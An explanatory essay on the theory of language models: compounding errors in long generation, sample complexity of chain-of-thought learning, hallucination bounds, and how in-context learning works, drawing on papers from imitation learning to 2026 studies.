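Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time, the task has 1,000 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

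$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is below 1 in 20,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the general formula as (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the chance of a wrong token after a correct prefix and T is the number of tokens. They trace versions of this argument to Yann LeCun, among others, and to older work on imitation learning.

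In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Pretraining on text is similar, with the writer as the expert and the next token as the action. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the i.i.d. assumption fails in imitation learning because the learner's actions affect its future inputs. For example, recordings of a good driver contain few views from the edge of the road, so a learner that drifts there has few examples to copy.

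Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert encountered, and let J be the expected total cost of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never gets back on track, it loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is therefore

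$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

For a sequence of T = 100 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, a classifier given 100 independent inputs would make 0.1 mistakes on average. A learner that never recovered from its first mistake would get about five steps wrong on average.

Quadratic growth can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous one. For instance, if each bit in a chain should copy the previous one, a mistake makes every later bit wrong until another mistake reverses it. At ε = 0.001, the formula quoted in the paper gives about 284 wrong outputs in 1,000 steps, whereas independent errors would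 give one.

Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for cases where recovery is possible. The extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can steer back onto the road in a few seconds, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T, but if the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T.

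The training method DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations that arise, and retrains on all the data collected so far. The learner gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own responses has a similar advantage, although it uses a score instead of an expert's correction. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that, in the worst case, learning from an expert who answers questions during training is no better than plain imitation.

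### Errors that training builds in

The formula (1 − ε)^T assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and goes wrong only when it generates. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that the model can fail to learn this during training. In teacher forcing, the standard way to train a language model, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens instead of its own outputs. This can make the later parts of an answer too easy to predict.

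They demonstrated the problem on a simple graph in which d separate paths lead out from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives the start and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model must write the nodes from start to goal. Only the first step needs planning, because each later node has only one way onward. Working backwards is easy, since only one path leads back from the goal.

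Under teacher forcing, the model can predict the third node by looking up the connection from the second, which is already in the input. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only errors on the first node can teach it to look ahead. To get that node right, it has to learn a whole chain of operations at once, with no training signal for getting only part of the chain right.

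Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a Mamba model on up to 200,000 of these graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same kind, the models found the right path only about 1/d of the time, the same as if they had picked the first step at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, even if it did not lead to the goal.

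Average accuracy per token would hide most of this failure. With five paths of four nodes each, a model that guesses the first node and gets the rest right averages 80% per token under teacher forcing. It completes only 20% of paths, while the formula for independent errors would predict 41%. The test graphs came from the same distribution as the training graphs, so unfamiliar inputs did not cause the failure.

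Training the models to write the path backwards greatly improved their accuracy. On some of the easier graphs, it also helped to replace the answer tokens in the input with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model had to work out the entire path from the graph.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can help a model that has learned a good plan but makes mistakes carrying it out, though not one that never learned to plan. This is a little too strong for their own task, because a program could reject paths that miss the goal and try others. But if a problem had k such choices in a row, each with d options, blind search might need d^k attempts. The task also requires the model to choose the first node before writing any intermediate steps. A model that could write the reversed path first would probably have no trouble.

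The two kinds of failure can combine. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that if a model hasn't learned the difficult first token, it will probably get that token wrong during generation and then have to continue from its own mistake. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between training, where the model continues from correct text, and generation, where it continues from its own output.

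### Does generated text drift?

Janus's essay "Simulators" gave some readers the impression that a base model could run a long simulation with reasonable accuracy. An early reply, *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, objected that as errors built up, purely generated text would soon stop resembling the training data. It added that future models might recognize their input as the work of a language model and then imitate older models whose outputs were in the training data. Text unlike the training data has no clearly correct continuation, because the loss does little to constrain predictions in contexts absent from training.

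The chain rule for KL divergence shows how small differences build up. If p is the distribution of human text and q the model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If the average gap is 0.01 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats. An observer who knew both distributions could then typically recognize a human text with odds of about 22,000 to one. A strong model reading a long passage of generated text may be in a similar position, so the prediction that models will recognize such text is plausible.

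But distinguishable text isn't necessarily bad. A model that slightly overuses one word becomes easy to identify over a long enough passage, but its arguments can still be sound. A commenter on the post noted that Janus's long simulations involved a fair amount of human steering, such as pruning bad branches. The objection was also about pure generation from base models. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own writing, so that writing is no longer unfamiliar, at least on the kinds of task the training covered.

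### What checking changes

The 37% figure depends on there being no repair. Suppose instead that a model notices and fixes a fraction c of its mistakes before they do any damage. The chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake becomes

$$\big(1-\varepsilon(1-c)\big)^T.$$

With 99.9% accuracy per step, this gives:

| Mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
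| None | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes can complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Success still declines exponentially with length, but the rate depends on the mistakes that survive checking. A coding agent, for example, can repair mistakes by running its program, reading the error message and trying again. Success declines faster when actions are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, because fewer mistakes can be repaired, which is also why u is large in the bound for the car that goes over a cliff.

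Writing more can even make an answer more reliable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. V3 had to count letters in a word that its tokenizer splits into multi-letter pieces. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter, which made each part of the problem easier, and correctly answered 1. The simple formula would have predicted that the longer response was more likely to be wrong.

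Letter counting shows that accuracy can rise with length, but the task is too short to show how far. On longer work, c depends on the task and the tools the model has for checking. Evaluators therefore directly measure how long a task models can complete instead of extrapolating from accuracy per token.

### How much data a long process needs

Learning theorists have asked whether a 1,000-step process takes more data to learn than a single step. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) represents a generator as a fixed function f that takes a string of tokens and returns the next one. Applying f to a prompt T times, appending each new token to the input, produces a chain of T tokens, the last of which is the answer. The learner knows a class of functions that includes f but doesn't know which of them is f.

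In chain-of-thought supervision, each training example is a prompt with its entire chain of steps, ending in the final answer. In end-to-end supervision, each example is a prompt with only the last token of that chain, which is the answer. Both are tested on predicting the last token for a new prompt.

The standard measure of difficulty for yes-or-no classification is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Reaching an error rate of η takes about d/η examples, ignoring smaller terms. Joshi and colleagues found that learning from final answers alone takes at most about T times as many, and that some classes need that many. When the training examples also show the intermediate steps, about d log T / η examples are enough.

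The logarithm comes from counting the ways a class can label a set of inputs. A set of m chains with T steps each contains mT one-step predictions, and a class of VC dimension d can label mT inputs in only about (mT)^d ways. The data needed grows with the logarithm of that number, which is about d log(mT).

Hanneke and colleagues then proved that the number of chains needed doesn't have to grow with T. When the training examples omit the intermediate steps, the number needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, counted a whole chain as wrong if any token was wrong. Even under this stricter criterion, learning the chain takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning a single step does in the worst case.

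This is consistent with the calculation of accumulating errors, because η in the theorems is the share of prompts on which the result is wrong, not the error rate per step. The same function f produces every token, so a learner that has found the right rule gets whole chains right. Longer chains also provide more data, since a chain of 1,000 steps has 1,000 labelled predictions. Joshi and colleagues point out that the number of chains needed would grow with T if every step had its own unrelated rule.

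Li's learning method is impractical because it builds an enormous graph for each new prompt. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieves the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method, which trains several generators on random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote on every token. Any one generator may make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, but the vote is right as long as most generators are right at each step, even if different ones fail at different steps. The number of generators needs to grow only with the logarithm of T.

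These results assume that every prompt has one correct chain, which some function in the class reproduces exactly, but a language model's outputs are random. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the theory to generators that assign a probability to each of two possible tokens and then sample one. The learner estimates the probability that the final token is 1, and the error is the KL divergence from the true probability. A visible chain is less informative here because each step shows one random draw instead of the right answer.

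Doron-Arad and colleagues found that length can again increase the number of samples needed, to some extent. The number of chains needed for error η is at most the number of single-step samples needed for the stricter error η/T, because KL errors add up over the chain's T steps. Learning from final answers takes at most roughly T/η times as many samples as learning from chains to a somewhat stricter accuracy, and some classes need that many. If both must reach exactly the same accuracy, no such limit holds for all classes.

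They also worked through a natural example, a logistic generator whose next-token probability depends on a weighted sum of the last d tokens. Here the memory length d is close to the number of parameters.

| What the learner must predict | Steps visible | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer, binary tokens | About d/η chains, for any T | From constant to proportional to T, depending on the class |
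| A probability, logistic generator, T = d² | At most about d/η chains | About d²/η answers |

For a memory of 100 tokens and a chain of 10,000 steps, learning from answers alone takes roughly 100 times as many examples as learning from full chains, ignoring logarithmic factors. Computationally efficient algorithms can learn this class from chains, but none can learn it from final answers in general if a standard assumption about the hardness of noisy parity problems is true.

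The theory helps explain why worked solutions are such useful training text. It applies less directly to reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, because that model tries out its own intermediate steps, whereas the answers-only learner receives a fixed set of examples.

### Generating from a language without identifying it

A classifier has to learn the boundary between its classes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a generator doesn't need the analogous knowledge of exactly which strings belong to its language.

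The setting is a game with a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, and reveals its strings one by one in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm outputs a string. It can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but it gets no feedback on whether its outputs are in K. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a string in K that the adversary hasn't yet revealed.

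The older problem is to identify the target language K from examples, and Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can do this in general. A simplified version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example uses integers instead of strings. The candidates for K are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the guess is "from −1 upwards", and so on forever. K is then the set of all integers, but the algorithm has guessed wrong infinitely often. Generating a new member of K is trivial, because any integer larger than those seen so far is valid.

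An obvious strategy is to generate from the first language in the list that contains every string revealed so far, moving on when a new string rules it out. This fails if a language listed before K contains all of K and more, because no string from K will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for smaller candidates. They call a language critical if it contains all the strings revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier language that also contains them.

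1. K eventually becomes critical and stays so. For each earlier language that doesn't contain all of K, the adversary must at some point reveal a string that rules it out. Only finitely many languages come before K, so this takes finitely many steps.
2. The critical languages are nested. Each one is a subset of the critical languages before it in the list.
3. At step t, the algorithm looks at the first t candidates and generates a new string from the last critical one. Once K is critical and among those t candidates, the last critical language is either K or a subset of K, so the string is valid.

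The algorithm generates without ever identifying which language is K. For a finite list of candidate languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a different algorithm, which generates correctly after a fixed number of distinct examples. No fixed number of examples guarantees identification, even with two candidates. Suppose one candidate contains all strings and the other contains all strings of even length. K could be either one however many even-length strings the adversary shows, but another even-length string is valid in both cases.

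For infinite lists, the theorem doesn't bound how long success takes, and the outputs may come from a smaller and smaller part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, where a generative model produces only a small range of outputs. They asked whether the trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable, and later papers such as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) have studied it. Kalai and colleagues summarize this work and report that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

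### Hallucination as misclassification

Kalai and colleagues require a generator to produce valid output and to approximate the distribution of its training text. They show that a generator that approximates this distribution will make errors whenever a related yes-or-no classification problem is hard. Classification theory therefore directly helps explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

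Divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training distribution p contains only valid strings, and the model's distribution is q. The model's error rate, err, is the probability q(E) that it generates an error. The classification problem, "Is It Valid?", uses a mixture D in which half the strings come from p and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The model can act as a classifier by calling a string valid if its probability under q is above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is this classifier's error rate, then

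$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Let A be the set of strings above the threshold and B the rest. The last term, δ = |q(A) − p(A)|, measures one kind of miscalibration. The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. Some errors lie above the threshold. Each adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's error rate, because of how D weights errors, but more than 1/|E| to the generator's. The generator's error rate from these strings is therefore at least twice the classifier's.
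2. Some valid strings lie below the threshold, and twice their contribution to the classifier's error rate is p(B). The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can fall on valid strings, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, must fall on errors.
3. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every string in A by a factor s and renormalize. At s = 1, the derivative of the log loss with respect to s is q(A) − p(A), which has absolute value δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, and training should already have made that change if the model is flexible enough. This argument follows Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration.

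Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of a sample that occurs only once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably never appear, and the model can only guess those.

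The exact theorem subtracts correction terms. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, they lower the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 19%, minus δ. With a million examples, they lower it to about 8%, minus δ.

Familiar causes of classification error also cause errors in generation when the facts do have a pattern. A trigram model, a type of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model assigns the same next-word probabilities to both, even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, the model must be wrong on them at least half the time. A classifier restricted to the same two words of context has the same problem.

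Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for calibrated base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it doesn't reproduce the distribution of text. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior. In the version of the work published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that tests that score only accuracy discourage it, because they reward guessing.

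The same δ reconciles the bound with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. Their algorithm can avoid errors by generating from a narrow part of the language, which may contain very little of the text that people write. Its δ is then close to 1, and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors. A base model can't do this without raising its pretraining loss, because it has to give probability to the whole range of its training text, including the birthdays of people mentioned only once.

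## Learning from examples in the prompt

A user can teach a language model a new task by listing a few examples in the prompt, without retraining it. This doesn't fit well with experience of classifiers, which suggests that a trained model is a fixed function and learns only when its weights change. A spam filter, for example, applies the same rule to every email until someone retrains it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) describes a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". If the examples had listed professions instead, a good continuation of the same final words would have been "a physicist", with no change to the weights.

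The model's weights θ stay fixed, and they determine a probability p_θ(y | D, x) for each answer y, given a list of examples D and a new question x. For any particular D, this is a classifier that takes x and returns probabilities for y, and a different D gives a different classifier. The weights therefore work like a training algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns a predictor. The predictor lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

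Reizinger and colleagues proved that low test loss doesn't guarantee that a model can learn from examples in its prompt, so the origin of this ability needs another explanation. One theory starts from the structure of the training text, and another from what a transformer's layers can compute.

### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

A biography usually stays a biography from the first sentence to the last. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to work out from the earlier ones what kind of document it is reading. This is the hidden concept in Xie and colleagues' model of training text, and they argue that a language model treats a prompt in the same way, with the task as the concept. The probability of an answer y is then an average over possible concepts c:

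$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The last factor is the probability of each task after reading the prompt, which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two tasks, one common and one rare, and the prior odds of the rare task are 1 to 99. If each example in the prompt is ten times as likely under the rare task as under the common one, each example multiplies the odds of the rare task by ten.

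| Examples in the prompt | Odds for the rare task | Probability of the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |

The odds are about even after two examples and about 100 to 1 after four. Someone who tried the model with one example and then with four might think it had learned a new skill. According to the Bayesian account, the model already had the skill, and the examples only raised the probability that this was the skill to use.

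Real prompts are messier because they join examples that would rarely appear next to each other in ordinary text. In a biography, "German" is more likely to come before an occupation than before "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such join can count as evidence against the right task. If the joins reduced the factor of ten to about 3.3, reaching even odds would take four examples instead of two. If they reduced it to less than one, adding examples would make the model less likely to find the right task.

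Xie and colleagues prove that enough examples lead to the right answer, assuming each example carries more information about the task than the joins between examples obscure. Longer examples help meet this condition because more of the prompt then looks like normal text. Both the questions and the answers in the examples provide evidence about the task.

They tested the theory on an artificial language with five concepts, training small networks on 1,000 documents containing about ten million tokens. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length. In-context learning failed when all the training documents had the same concept, and also when they replaced the language's structure with random transitions between tokens. It also failed on prompts from concepts that were absent from the training documents, as one would expect if the model only uses the examples to select among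 tasks it already knows.

These networks also show that models with similar losses can differ in how well they learn from examples in the prompt. A 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81% of the prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did better because its design resembles the process that generated the language.

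### Gradient descent in the forward pass

The other theory is about the forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that during this run, the network in effect trains a small temporary model on the examples in the prompt, without changing its own weights.

Their central case is linear regression. The temporary model predicts y = Wx, and its loss on N examples is the average squared error, divided by two for convenience. If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes it to

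$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^{\top}.$$

The prediction for a new input x_q is therefore

$$\hat{y}_q = \Delta W\, x_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

This sum has the same form as a transformer's attention layer, which compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up information from the earlier tokens, weighted by how well each one matches. Here x_i · x_q measures the match and y_i is the information. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, the new input is (1, 1), and η/N is 1. The layer outputs 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, the same answer as the linear rule that fits both examples.

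Standard attention rescales the match scores so that they are positive and add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues removed this rescaling, which gives linear attention. They showed that one linear attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent, so a stack of layers can carry out several.

A network that can perform gradient descent might not learn to do so. von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on an endless supply of random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, with the sole objective of predicting the final answer. The trained layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. Blending its weights with those of the hand-built layer gave the same loss. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for the curvature of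 the loss.

This is good evidence about small networks trained only on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain just part of in-context learning, since ordinary transformers have other components and train on text.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The two accounts often make the same predictions. If the rule behind some noisy data is linear and its coefficients come from a bell curve, the best Bayesian prediction comes from ridge regression, a version of linear regression that favours small coefficients. Gradient descent can compute the same prediction. A transformer could therefore use gradient descent to follow Bayes' rule, and we couldn't tell from an experiment on this kind of regression which description is better.

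The gradient descent and Bayesian accounts differ if gradient descent is meant literally, as a procedure that starts from zero and treats the examples as an unordered set. In the formula above, shuffling the examples leaves the sum unchanged. The procedure also gives no preference to rules that were common in the training text. A Bayesian model of text would favor common tasks and use patterns in the order of the examples.

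Experiments on pretrained language models support the Bayesian predictions on both points. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each pair had a meaningless label, "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a straight line it fell on, and the researchers varied the line's angle. The model did better when the line was the 45° diagonal, where the label depends on which number is larger, a comparison that is common in ordinary text. When the true line was at 30° or 60°, the model's boundary was closer to the diagonal than the true line was.

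The order of the examples had a larger effect. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated (Baz, Rud, Baz, Rud), the model continued the alternation, so it gave every new pair the same label regardless of the numbers. It did this even for pairs that the prompt had labelled the other way. The alternation would not have affected a linear classifier trained on the same balanced dataset with full-batch gradient descent. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that models of this size infer a task using expectations from pretraining and do not literally run gradient descent.

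A more flexible version of the gradient-descent account could still be right. The temporary model might start from a learned guess instead of zero, or use features that include each example's position. The experiments also don't show that language models follow Bayes' rule exactly, and research on unfamiliar tasks suggests that transformers sometimes don't.

### From familiar tasks to the whole task space

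Under Bayes' rule, a task with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, no matter how many examples support it. An exact Bayesian learner with a prior limited to its training tasks would therefore never adopt any other task. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on a limited range of tasks could sometimes adopt tasks outside that range.

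Each task was a linear rule y = w · x, where w was a vector of ten coefficients with length one, so every possible task was a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks came only from a cap around one point, the pole, and each prompt held up to 50 examples. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers, widening the cap in steps of 15° from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere). They then tested each transformer on tasks at every distance from the pole.

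With caps narrower than about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks from inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost directly opposite the pole. Adding random noise to the answers raised this threshold to about 135°.

When the prompt contained few examples, the specialized solution beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on tasks inside the cap because it could use information about likely values of w. The wider the cap, the less this information helps, which may be why training then settles on a general method. The training loss doesn't directly reward success outside the cap, so the general solution must come partly from inductive bias. The general solution beats the exact Bayesian learner on unfamiliar tasks because it doesn't fit the training tasks exactly.

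A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions, which is more than the angle suggests. But Goddard and colleagues found the switch at roughly the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%, so the share of tasks seen in training can't be what sets the threshold. Changing the network's depth from two layers to ten didn't move the threshold either.

The number of distinct training tasks also mattered. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. Models trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even from inside the cap. Models trained on more tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks from that cap. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap handled tasks from the entire sphere. This helps explain the earlier failure on unseen concepts, since Xie and colleagues had trained on just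 five.

The switch also appeared in a classification task and in nonlinear regression, at angles between about 60° and 135° depending on the set-up. Other studies cited by Goddard and colleagues found that transformers mostly fail when the test tasks use a different kind of rule, or coefficients at right angles to all those in training. Nobody knows how to measure the corresponding angle for web text. In practice, success on an unusual task doesn't prove that the task was in the training data.

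### Do the labels in the prompt matter?

Supervised classification needs correct labels. The image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images. Early experiments on prompts gave a very different result.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two ways of scoring answers, on 26 datasets that covered tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt usually had 16 examples.

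Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. It generally fell by 3 to 16 points when Min and colleagues replaced the texts with unrelated sentences. With the more usual scoring method, it fell by 5 to 16 points when they replaced the labels with random English words. The models apparently used the examples to recognize the kind of text and the set of possible answers, and relied on pretraining to match texts to answers.

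The Bayesian account can explain this. Suppose a model is choosing between ordinary sentiment labelling and a reversed version in which "positive" means negative. If a reversed label multiplies the odds of the reversed task by ten, a correct label divides them by ten. Random labels in a two-class task are right about half the time, so the evidence cancels out and the model keeps its prior preference for ordinary labelling. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) proves more generally that a context with no information about the right answer can still help by correcting the model's general expectations, such as those about the format and the possible labels.

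Consistently reversed labels should have a different effect, because all the examples then support the same rule. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using 16 examples of each class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all labels reversed. If it had reversed every answer it gave with correct labels, it would have scored 9.7%. Small models barely changed their answers.

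Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override pretraining emerges with scale, but the evidence is less clear-cut. They classed all the original GPT-3 models as small because none scored below chance on reversed labels, although the largest seems to have 175 billion parameters. The size of text-davinci-002 was not public. Google's PaLM is a better test because its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size. PaLM scored as low as 31% on reversed labels.

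Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. The tuned versions of PaLM never scored below chance on reversed labels, so they were less likely to abandon the usual meanings. But they were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", where the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the untuned one by 9.6% and nearly matched a model almost eight times its size.

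Later work confirmed that labels matter but did not show that models can always learn new ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that a Bayesian learner would adapt to reversed or meaningless labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that small models given reversed labels on two sets of film reviews followed them 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance, so they neither kept the labels' usual meaning nor learned the new one.

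The general claim that language models ignore the labels in a prompt is therefore out of date. How closely a model follows them depends on the model, its post-training, and whether the examples agree with one another. Almost all of these experiments used models that are small or several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how readily a 2026 frontier model would follow reversed labels.

### The same data in the prompt or in the weights

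Even if a prompt can serve as a training set, it can matter whether a developer puts new facts in the prompt or fine-tunes the model on them. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods directly and found large differences in what the model could infer.

One of their tests used the reversal curse, a known failure in which a model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. The dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description in training. The test measured which of four names the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the description.

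Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero after fine-tuning on the 3,600 training examples, but nearly 100% with the whole dataset in its prompt instead. Guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always preferred wrong names that had followed descriptions in training. Those names came from a second group of celebrities in the dataset, whose names appeared both before and after their descriptions.

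The training loss makes this failure less surprising. The loss on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but has no term for predicting A after B. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to look up either part of it.

Lampinen and colleagues then used what the model could infer from text in its prompt to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, then gave it the full dataset and asked what followed from each document in combination with the others. Adding these outputs to the fine-tuning data raised the score on the reversed celebrity questions close to the score with the dataset in the prompt.

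The other datasets used invented words, so the facts couldn't have appeared in the pretraining data. One had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. Another had 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The largest had 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones.

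| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Data in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near 100% | Similar to the prompt |
| Invented comparisons, reversed | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Invented syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Reversals and syllogisms about categories | Weakest | Moderately better | Often better than the prompt |
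| Categories with only one known fact | Poor | Hardly better | Still poor |

On the category data, plain fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. If the training data includes both "birds include eagles" and the fact that eagles have wings, the model can also infer from the wings that eagles are birds. The reversal curse is therefore strongest for isolated facts.

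A model derived all the added inferences from the original data, so they contain no new information about the celebrities or categories, but they make existing information easier to use. The result on reversals is less impressive than it looks because the instructions for rephrasing sentences included examples of reversals. The main experiments also used a single model from 2024, although other researchers had seen the reversal curse in several models.

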